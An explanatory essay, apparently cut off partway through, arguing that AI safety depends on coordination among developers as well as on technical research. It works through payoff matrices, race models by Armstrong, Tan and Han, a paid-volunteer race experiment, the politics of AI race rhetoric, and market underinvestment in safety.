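# Why AI safety is a societal coordination problem and not only a machine-learning research problem

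## The claim and the ideas behind it

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is technical work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers try to train systems that behave as people intend, and to detect when they don't. Some economists, political scientists and machine-learning researchers argue that all of this work could succeed and the world could still end up with dangerous AI.

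The argument is that AI safety depends on two conditions. Somebody must find a method of building powerful AI safely, and everyone able to cause serious harm with AI must then adopt that method or refrain from building the dangerous kind of system. Machine-learning research addresses the first condition. The second depends largely on institutions and incentives, including what the safe method costs, what the law demands, who bears the consequences when a developer skips it, and what each developer expects its rivals to do. *alignment is not all you need*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes how the first condition can be met without the second, because being first to deploy is worth so much that developers rush and never properly implement a solution that exists on paper.

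The research is still just as important, because without a safe method there is nothing to adopt. The claim includes the word "largely" because research can affect adoption too. A cheap method meets less resistance than an expensive one, and some people expect a good enough breakthrough to make most coordination unnecessary.

### What alignment leaves open

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes alignment from safety, though people often use the words interchangeably. It defines an aligned system as one that is "trying" to do what its developer wants, and a safe system as one that is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. An aligned system can still cause harm if it fails at what it tries to do, or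 if it succeeds for a developer who wants something dangerous. The paper uses "assurance" for any evidence that a system is safe or aligned. A developer can easily have a safe system without having the evidence to convince anyone else.

David Krueger's *Sociotechnical AI safety* (2023), a short talk to other safety researchers, made the same distinction with a thought experiment in which everybody wakes up tomorrow a thousand times smarter. Many rules and customs survive partly because people are too limited to exploit the gaps in them, and people would start exploiting those gaps at once. A world in which every user had a powerful AI perfectly aligned with that user might look similar, a little like anarchy, although Krueger allowed that society might adapt if the change came smoothly. If the AI were instead perfectly aligned with its developer, it would be as though one chief executive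 had woken up a million times smarter (his example was Sam Altman of OpenAI), and the danger would be an extreme concentration of power.

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay from Krueger's newsletter, traces some of the confusion to the origin of the word "alignment", which people invented as a name for the hard technical part of keeping AI from destroying humanity. Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, does not think anyone has solved that part either. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI safely, and asked for international action to slow or pause its development.

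### Why a developer might leave a safe method unused

The argument about adoption is older than the current AI industry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that skimp on precautions to finish first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this concern to companies that must consider customers, regulators and lawsuits. All three worked at OpenAI, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

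The argument starts from safety cost, which is the money, time and performance a developer gives up for the sake of safety. Testing takes staff and delays a launch. A speed cap makes a self-driving car safer but slower, and a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition loses the revenue. Many writers call this cost an "alignment tax", a phrase Krueger hates because it suggests that paying the tax gets you an aligned system. He thinks a good part of the cost goes on finding out whether the system is safe at all. He also expects the safety cost of human oversight to become very high, because an organisation that takes weeks to discuss its results will be competing with systems that act in milliseconds.

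Companies pay for safety when their customers want it and can judge it. Few people would pay much for a car without working brakes. The incentive weakens when the harm falls on somebody else. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside the decision an externality. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyers. Krueger's example is a system that earns its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With roughly eight billion people alive, that means about 8,000 expected deaths, while the owner's own risk of dying is only one in a million. Krueger said he would like to think he would turn the deal down, and added that if systems like that exist, we are probably all going to die very quickly.

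Protection from such a disaster is also a public good, which means it benefits everyone, including those who did not pay for it. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) use the standard economic definition, under which one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease both qualify. (Krueger said "common good" but meant a public good. In the scheme that Blomquist and colleagues follow, a common good is open to all but can run out, like ocean fish stocks.) A developer that pays for extra care therefore keeps only part of the benefit, and it benefits from its rivals' care for free. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same mismatch in spending on the robustness of the wider AI ecosystem, where a few bear the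 costs of benefits that are spread widely.

Several developers with these incentives in the same market may face a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would. Such problems can benefit the public, as when a price war lowers what shoppers pay, but a race to the bottom on safety harms both the public and the companies.

Askell and colleagues made a small but important change to the textbook definition. The social theorist Jon Elster required that each party gain by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues require only that each party gain by not cooperating given what it expects others to do. Their definition therefore covers two quite different games.

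### Two games in one table

Take two developers, A and B. Each can be careful or can rush, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 or 2 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4 or 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each be careful or rush. If both are careful, they get 3 each, and if both rush, they get 1 each. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. A does better by rushing whether B is careful (4 against 3) or rushes (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because even a developer that is certain its rival will be careful gains a point by rushing. Something has to change the payoffs. If a regulator takes 2 points from anyone who rushes, rushing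 brings 2 against a careful rival and −1 against one that rushes, so being careful is better in both cases.

Now suppose the lone rusher gets only 2, perhaps because an accident would ruin it too. A does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better by rushing if B rushes (1 against 0). This is an assurance game with two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing its choice alone: both careful, or both rushing. Both players prefer the first, and no fine is needed to keep them there, but each needs a reason to believe the other will be careful. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful.

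*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this game a trust dilemma and explains why verification (checking from outside whether a party keeps its promise) can be enough to solve it. Inspections don't change the payoffs in the table. They work because they show each side what the other is doing, and neither side wants to be the only one rushing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the same inspections would reveal the rushing but wouldn't stop it unless someone penalized it.

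Developers interact repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that the prospect of later retaliation lowers the gain from rushing, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can resemble an assurance game. They therefore regard their one-shot analysis as too pessimistic. This is less reassuring if AI advances very fast, because there may not be many rounds.

Strictly, a coordination problem is one in which the players want to match each other, as in the assurance game. Writers on AI use "coordination" loosely, for both games. They also disagree on related terms. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, put race dynamics and collective action problems under separate headings but describe a race to the bottom as resulting in a collective action problem. Because the labels are a poor guide to what would help in a given case, it is better to ask what a developer would do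 if it were sure its rivals were being careful.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues turned the table into a general rule. Write $a$ for a developer's payoff when both are careful, $b$ for being careful while the other rushes, $c$ for rushing while the other is careful, and $d$ for both rushing. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the other's being careful. Then care is the better bet when

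$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d.$$

Each of the five quantities in that line gives a factor that favours cooperation. Most of the everyday examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a plain-language companion to the paper.

| Factor | What has to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | $p$ goes up | Companies disclose what resources they put into safety |
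| Shared upside | $a$ goes up | Fraud and risk specialists from different firms swap methods at joint events |
| Low exposure | $b$ goes up | EU law required lead-free solder, so a maker that kept using lead could not take those sales from its rivals |
| Low advantage | $c$ goes down | A USB plug that departs from the standard fits hardly anything |
| Shared downside | $d$ goes down | After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, nuclear companies set up and funded their own inspection body |

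In an assurance game the rule gives a minimum level of trust,

$$p > \frac{d-b}{(a-c)+(d-b)},$$

which is one half for the numbers used above. Raising $a$ or lowering $c$ by a single point brings it down to one third, and so does raising $b$ or lowering $d$ by half a point. In the prisoner's dilemma no level of trust is high enough. There $c$ has to fall below $a$, or $a$ rise above $c$, before trust can do anything. This fits a remark Askell and colleagues make in a footnote: every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the assurance game (their name for it is the Stag Hunt), while only some of the adjustments that solve the assurance game would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

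The factors also affect one another. A company has more reason to trust a rival that it sees has less to gain from rushing, and if one company visibly loses trust in the other, the other has reason to trust it less in return. Cooperation can therefore build up or break down. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete as hard as before for customers and in research, provided that each keeps its precautions at an acceptable level.

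Drug companies show that rushing to market doesn't have to compromise safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure already make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it. In the table's terms, other people have spent decades lowering $c$ and $d$.

The analysis has weaknesses, most of which its authors point out. Real developers choose among many levels of care. They can neglect safety without realising it, and they cannot always tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. The argument also depends on there being at least a moderate advantage to being first, but in many markets latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Where speed brings little advantage, developers have little reason to race. Askell and colleagues present their paper as a study of the more pessimistic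 scenarios and do not predict that AI will follow one.

### Which game the developers are in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People who want their country to race to build it tend to assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the rival state does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out that reasoning in a payoff matrix and rejects it, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, may bring less than its advocates hope, and makes the rival more likely to race too.

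Katzke and Futerman reach a similar answer for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly everything. They accept the premise behind racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes the race dangerous, because rivals might attack to stop it and the winner might lose control of what it had built. Two states that understood this would both prefer mutual restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table seems to list the column player's number first. Read in the usual order, it describes a game in which nobody should race.) With those figures, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still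 work. But the figures are illustrative, and a government that thought the dangers were remote would choose different ones.

One of their numerical examples shows how trust can change a state's decision even when everyone takes the danger seriously. A state thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance its rival will build one, which it considers equally disastrous, so it builds. If a treaty, inspections or other means brought that 20% below 10%, the state would hold back, even though it still saw the same risk in building.

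Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, objects to the assumption that restraint is hopeless. She points out that four of the people supposedly caught in the arms race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. If they mean it, it is at least odd to assume that each would want to rush past rivals who had stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the newest formal treatment, models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at its own steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria, much as in the assurance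 game. When the risk is high, pacing remains an equilibrium but racing does not. At the lowest levels of risk, the two firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they face no dilemma between themselves. Any conflict is with outsiders, who would also suffer in a disaster but whose losses the model does not count in the firms' payoffs.

In this model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. But even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can possibly move, racing remains an equilibrium if the risk is low enough. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. The longer the firm can hide them, the more tempting it becomes to break away from a shared slowdown.

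## How a race between developers lowers safety

In the payoff tables a developer could only be careful or rush, but real developers can trim their precautions a little, and then a little more when a rival does the same. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues includes these gradual cuts. It is still about the simplest way to see how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can end up with very little protection against one.

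### Choosing how careful to be

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, $c$, that is fixed during the race, and chooses a safety level, $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

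Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. A team with $e=0$ doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with $e=1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by $D$. Suppose the leader picks safety $s$. To overtake, the rival has to drop its own safety just below $s-D$, and its expected payoff is then about $s-D$. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability $s$ and the rival gets $s(1-e)$. Overtaking therefore pays when

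$$s - D > s(1-e), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s > \frac{D}{e}.$$

So the leader can afford safety of $D/e$, or 1 if $D/e$ is larger than 1. If it is any more careful than that, the rival gains by being less careful and winning. With a lead of 0.2:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the steps. (One wrinkle: $D/e$ is a ceiling. When enmity is below 1 the game also has equilibria in which the leader is less careful, anywhere down to $D$, because the rival has already cut its own safety so far that any extra care would hand it the win. A rival in that position would regret winning, so it seems reasonable to concentrate on the safest equilibrium, but it is the optimistic choice.)

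The leader wins in every row of that table, but the rival still affects how dangerous the winning AI is, even though it never builds anything. Both are worse off as a result. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.4 for the leader and 0.2 for the rival, compared with 1 and 0.5 if the leader were fully careful. They can't reach that outcome by themselves, because a fully careful leader would tempt the rival to overtake.

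### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is close to 0, cutting corners decides it, and the only equilibrium is to take no precautions at all. They solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting $\mu = 1$ into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

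| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column. But adding teams can lower the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With $\mu = 6$ and enmity 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to about 0.5% with five. Here only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

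The authors were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Their abstract goes further and claims that danger rises the more the teams know, but their table shows that full information is safer than partial information at an enmity of 0.5. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to share information where enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep it secret elsewhere.

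This is consistent with the case for inspections in the assurance game, because the information is of a different kind. The teams in Armstrong's model learn how capable their rivals are, but they have no way to make promises about safety or check them. The report acknowledges in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need, and secrecy also weakens the shared slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's model. News that a rival is close may therefore be harmful in an open race, even if proof that the rival is keeping an agreement would be helpful.

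### When the loser shares the disaster

Fear of disaster restrains the teams in Armstrong's model, but not enough. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that near the end of a race, this fear may not restrain anyone.

In Tan's model two players can each deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Write $V$ for the prize, $I$ for what deployment costs, $\pi$ for the probability that the AI turns out safe, and $C$ for what a catastrophe would cost each player. (Tan's own letter for the last of these is $D$.) The player who deploys first expects $\pi V - (1-\pi)C - I$. The one who comes second gets no prize but suffers the same catastrophe, so it expects $-(1-\pi)C$. Subtract one from the other and $C$ disappears:

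$$\text{first} - \text{second} = \pi V - I.$$

Suppose the prize is 5, deployment costs 1 and the AI has a 50% chance of being safe. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for each player, the expected value is −3.5 for deploying first and −5 for coming second. If the loss is 100, the values are −48.5 and −50. Deploying first is better by 1.5 in both cases, although both players expect to be worse off than if AGI had never existed.

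Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which going first beats coming second, even though deployment is not worth the risk on its own merits. If a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for each developer, the region runs from 2 to 12. If both developers' losses are counted, deployment is worth the risk only when the prize exceeds 22. A worse catastrophe raises the region's upper limit but not its lower one, so the region grows.

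So far the two players agree on the odds. Suppose instead that each thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first now has a second attraction, because it replaces a more dangerous AI with a less dangerous one. Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium":

$$C\,(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}}).$$

If a catastrophe is a loss of 10, the premium is 1. If it is a loss of 100, the premium is 10, and the total advantage of going first rises from 3 to 12. The size of the catastrophe matters again here, but now a larger one gives developers more reason to hurry. Whoever fears it most and trusts the rival least has the most reason. On this account, a limited AI accident that frightened everybody would speed up the race, unless it also led governments to change the payoffs.

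Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, each of whom has presented his company's progress as a safeguard against somebody worse. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that is motive and how much is justification. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest. If one is, then in the model his company's victory would be less dangerous than a rival's at the same moment. But in the model AI also becomes safer the longer researchers work on safety before deployment, so a company that hurries lowers the odds of a safe outcome, which it is trying to improve.

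The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if you hold back, your rival will certainly deploy. In the earlier example with equal odds, the rival might instead have a 20% chance of holding back too, in which case nothing happens to anyone. Waiting is then worth −4 when a catastrophe is worth −10, so deploying is still slightly better at −3.5. But when a catastrophe is worth −100, waiting is worth −40 and deploying −48.5, so a rational player waits. A small chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make fear of the catastrophe affect the decision again. An earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that cooperation could be stable when the danger was large enough. Tan acknowledges his assumption and replies that their model describes players before a race starts, while his describes players already in one. The suicide region therefore applies to players who have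 already concluded that their rival won't hold back, and Tan's model doesn't establish whether that conclusion is justified.

### Short races and long ones

In both models, one AI ends the contest. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) spreads the race over many rounds, with some income from AI products in each round and a big prize at the end. Safe teams pay a cost and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams avoid the cost and move at a higher speed, $s$ (no longer a safety level), but with probability $p$ they suffer a setback that wipes out their earnings. Teams copy whichever strategies seem to be earning the most instead of calculating an equilibrium, as is usual in evolutionary game theory.

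When the race is short, the final prize swamps everything else and the results come down to two thresholds. A world of unsafe teams collects the prize $s$ times as fast as a world of safe ones but keeps it only with probability $1-p$. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a group when $s(1-p)$ is below 1, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Imitation follows a different threshold. Imagine a team that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent. If it is safe, it gets half the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one. If it is unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe opponent and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total, and gets it $s$ times as fast. Safe behaviour spreads only if

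$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

When unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as careful ones, how teams behave depends on the risk of a setback. If the risk is above 78%, teams are careful without any regulation. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better by being careful, but they all end up unsafe. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that speed is better for everybody and regulation would do harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses the same boundaries. As more teams join the race, the middle range widens until teams are no longer careful without regulation at any level of risk, because a larger group is more likely to contain one unsafe team that wins.

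Han and colleagues' conclusion about low risks rests on defining social welfare as the teams' average earnings, which leaves out people outside the race. A 30% chance of losing its own investment may be worth it to a team for a faster product, but the model doesn't support leaving a race unregulated when the 30% chance is of a disaster that also hits the public. They did test a version in which the racing teams share the setback, and the thresholds for short races did not change.

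In long races, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and safe strategies usually take over. Han and colleagues also model monitoring, which gives unsafe teams some chance in each round of being caught and earning nothing for that round. Monitoring works much better in long races, where teams depend on this income. It hardly matters in a short race, where a team can lose all of it and still come out ahead by winning.

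### An experiment with paid players

Until recently, hardly anyone had directly tested whether people behave like any of these teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports the results of a race between paid volunteers. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and had usable data from 338 for the main analysis.

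Each player acted as a company racing one competitor. Each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid a little more that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

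Only a player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to choose Safe more often than players facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe in about 56% of the analysed rounds. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

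The 10% group played later, after the first results had failed to match the original model, and chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the round-by-round analysis. The groups also played at different times and differed in make-up (69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group). So there is only weak evidence that players responded to the size of the risk.

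After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns that might explain the players' choices. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last move. In one version of the analysis, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. The type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, showed a weaker effect. Among players whose own last move was Safe, those whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had only about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next, and this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

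The evidence on falling behind, which the paper's title mentions, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players were more likely to choose Unsafe the further behind they were, and less likely the further ahead ($p = 0.048$). This result is only just significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice ($p = 0.113$). After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship is slightly reversed. These findings are exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. I would want to see a new experiment designed to test them, including a group playing without a rival, because every player in this one had a competitor.

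The players' expected earnings give an idea of what they were up against. Over an average game of nine rounds, with each player sticking to one choice throughout, the figures in units are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, the race is an assurance game. Two players who always choose Safe earn far more than two who always choose Unsafe, and neither of the Safe players gains by switching permanently to Unsafe. But players could also mix their moves, and one Unsafe step against a rival who always plays Safe wins the race by half a step at about a ninth of the maximum risk. Always playing Safe was therefore not a stable outcome, and some unsafe play made sense. Choosing Unsafe more than half the time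 when the maximum risk is 90% is much harder to justify financially.

Players in this game bore all the losses from the risks they took, which affects how far the findings apply to AI. Self-interest could therefore have restrained them, but it did so poorly. At the 90% level, the researchers' model favours starting Safe and then copying the rival, partly because a player who stays half a step behind a reckless rival can't suffer a setback. Staying behind would not protect anyone from a shared catastrophe, so a selfish player would have less reason to hang back, as in Tan's model, and would ignore the part of the damage that fell on others. On the other hand, people may be more careful when a mistake would hurt someone else, which this experiment could not test. The 56% is not an estimate of how often an AI company would cut corners.

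### Changing the assumptions

How worrying these models are depends heavily on their assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. In Tan's model, giving the loser a share weakens the incentive to deploy first, and an equal split removes it. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 10, the loser's share would have to be about 45% to delay deployment until it was worth the risk to both players together. Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether AI development has a single prize. Companies that earn money from each generation of AI look more like the teams in a long race, who tend to stay careful. Someone who expects an early lead to set off recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building ever more capable successors, will think the short race is the right model.

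All of the models also treat safety as something that slows a team down. Sometimes it does the opposite, since a reliable system is easier to sell and to build on. Armstrong's formula can show what cheaper safety would do. If each unit of safety costs a team only $k$ units of score, the leader can afford

$$s = \frac{D}{k\,e}$$

up to the limit of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, halving the cost of safety raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Machine-learning research can therefore make a race less dangerous without anyone agreeing to anything, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. But if the two teams are level, $D$ is zero and so is the leader's safety, however cheap safety has become, unless it costs nothing at all.

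The models also assume that players are rational. Armstrong's teams, for example, know exactly how dangerous their own AI is. A real team might overestimate its precautions and so cut them further, which would improve its chance of winning. The experiment gives another reason to doubt the assumption, because Fernández Domingos and Han had to add a good deal of random behaviour to their model to match what the volunteers did. People can also be more cautious than the models predict, and refuse to gamble with everyone's lives even when the payoffs favour it.

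### Talking a race into being

Two of the quantities in these models, how bad it would be if the rival won and how likely the rival is to hold back, are mainly matters of belief. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of a race as a risk in addition to those of an actual race. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. But they worried that it could also help produce the race it described, because people who believe they are in a race have a reason to cut corners.

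Armstrong's formula illustrates how much that could matter. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2, and a few years of speeches raise enmity from 0.2 to 1. The leader's level of safety then drops from 1 to 0.2, even though nobody has become more capable. Han and colleagues also named rhetoric about how close AGI is as something that might strongly affect a race, though they left it out of their model.

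There is plenty of evidence that companies use talk of a race to influence governments. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, ran a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. *Against the new space race* similarly criticises comparisons with the space race for presenting technology as a zero-sum contest and putting pressure on governments to regulate less.

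It is less clear whether the story is false. Transformer points out that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, and that the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop it. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. American companies would also still compete with one another if China had no interest in AGI. The article's author co-wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the article is better read as a fuller statement of his argument than as an independent test of it.

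There is less evidence that talk of a race has changed anyone's behaviour. The best example in the article comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the American government published its AI Action Plan in 2025. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

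## Why the market pays too little for safety

A company with no rivals could still spend too little on safety, because most of the damage from a serious AI accident would fall on other people. Competition makes the underspending worse.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. An AI company can buy a safety measure for \$1 billion, which would cut the chance of a certain accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the company \$10 billion. It would cost society as a whole, the company included, \$500 billion. In billions of dollars, the measure is worth

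$$0.01 \times 10 = 0.1 \text{ to the company}, \qquad 0.01 \times 500 = 5 \text{ to society.}$$

The company would spend \$1 billion to save a tenth of that, so it declines, and society misses a net gain of \$4 billion. The company may know the risk precisely and still be better off financially without the measure.

The company would buy the measure if researchers cut its price by more than a factor of ten, to below \$0.1 billion. It would also buy if its own loss from the accident rose above \$100 billion, which depends mainly on liability law and insurance. But Askell and colleagues note that a company may give too little weight to the very worst accidents because it can't pay out more than it has. Suppose the invented company owns \$10 billion in total. If the accident were ten times as bad, the measure would be worth \$50 billion to society but still only \$0.1 billion to the company.

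### What society would be willing to pay

The \$500 billion is made up, but economists have tried to estimate what real societies should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value people place on avoiding a risk of death. Its figures imply about \$10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth \$100,000 to each person. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP every year, depending on how much the spending achieves. Most of the scenarios Jones modelled justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

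*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a higher figure. It models a benevolent planner who weighs the growth that AI might bring against the chance of extinction. Even if the risk were about 1%, the bottom of the range of AI experts' estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid it. The paper puts actual spending on AI safety and alignment at close to zero percent of GDP.

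These are estimates of the value of eliminating the danger, and research that might fail is worth less. They also depend on probabilities that nobody can measure. Still, 1% of American GDP is roughly \$300 billion a year, so safety spending would fall short even if the estimates were many times too high.

### Harms that are hard to pin on anyone

The hypothetical company knew what an accident would cost it, but in practice it is often unclear who caused a harm or who should pay. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with over 100 expert contributors, lists this uncertainty among the market failures that make AI risks difficult to manage. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

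Their example is an AI system that someone uses to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't reflected in the product's price. That victim is identifiable, but Askell and colleagues give a more diffuse example, in which people lose trust in what they read online. Many companies may contribute to the loss, and it would be hard to hold any one of them responsible. When the harm is delayed, it can fall on future generations, who can't sue a company or stop buying from it.

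Harm is hard to trace partly because several parties contribute to most AI products. One company trains the model, another builds an application on it, a third deploys the application, and other people use it. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can handle this. They also point out that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a single fault can cause problems in all of them at once.

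### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

It matters which of these companies pays for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that use it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic model, only the agencies suffer from such accidents, through fines or a damaged reputation.

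The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee for using the model, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ determines how much imperfect training adds to it. The provider trains on $n$ examples and the agency on $k$ of its own. The exponent $\rho$ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples fit the agency's business less well, and $\beta$ sets how quickly more training reduces accidents. The provider's training helps every agency, while an agency's own training helps only that agency.

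Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole has no more customers than before.

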